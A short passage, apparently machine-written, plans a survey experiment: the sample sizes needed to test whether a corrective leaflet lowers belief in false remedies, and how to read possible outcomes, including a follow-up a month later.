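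The experiment would need about 360 people in each group, or 1,440 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share who favour a false remedy. If one person in ten describes the judgement motive without prompting, the researchers would have to question more than 14,000 people to find that many. That share is unknown, so they should run a small pilot first to estimate it.

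If the new leaflet changed readers' explanations but not their choice of remedies, correcting the motive would be accurate but of little practical use, and a shorter leaflet about testing would be enough. If readers dropped the false remedies but also cared less about the danger, the group would need a better example or a clearer request. A follow-up a month later would show whether readers still remembered the correction or had gone back to imagining a machine that condemns them.
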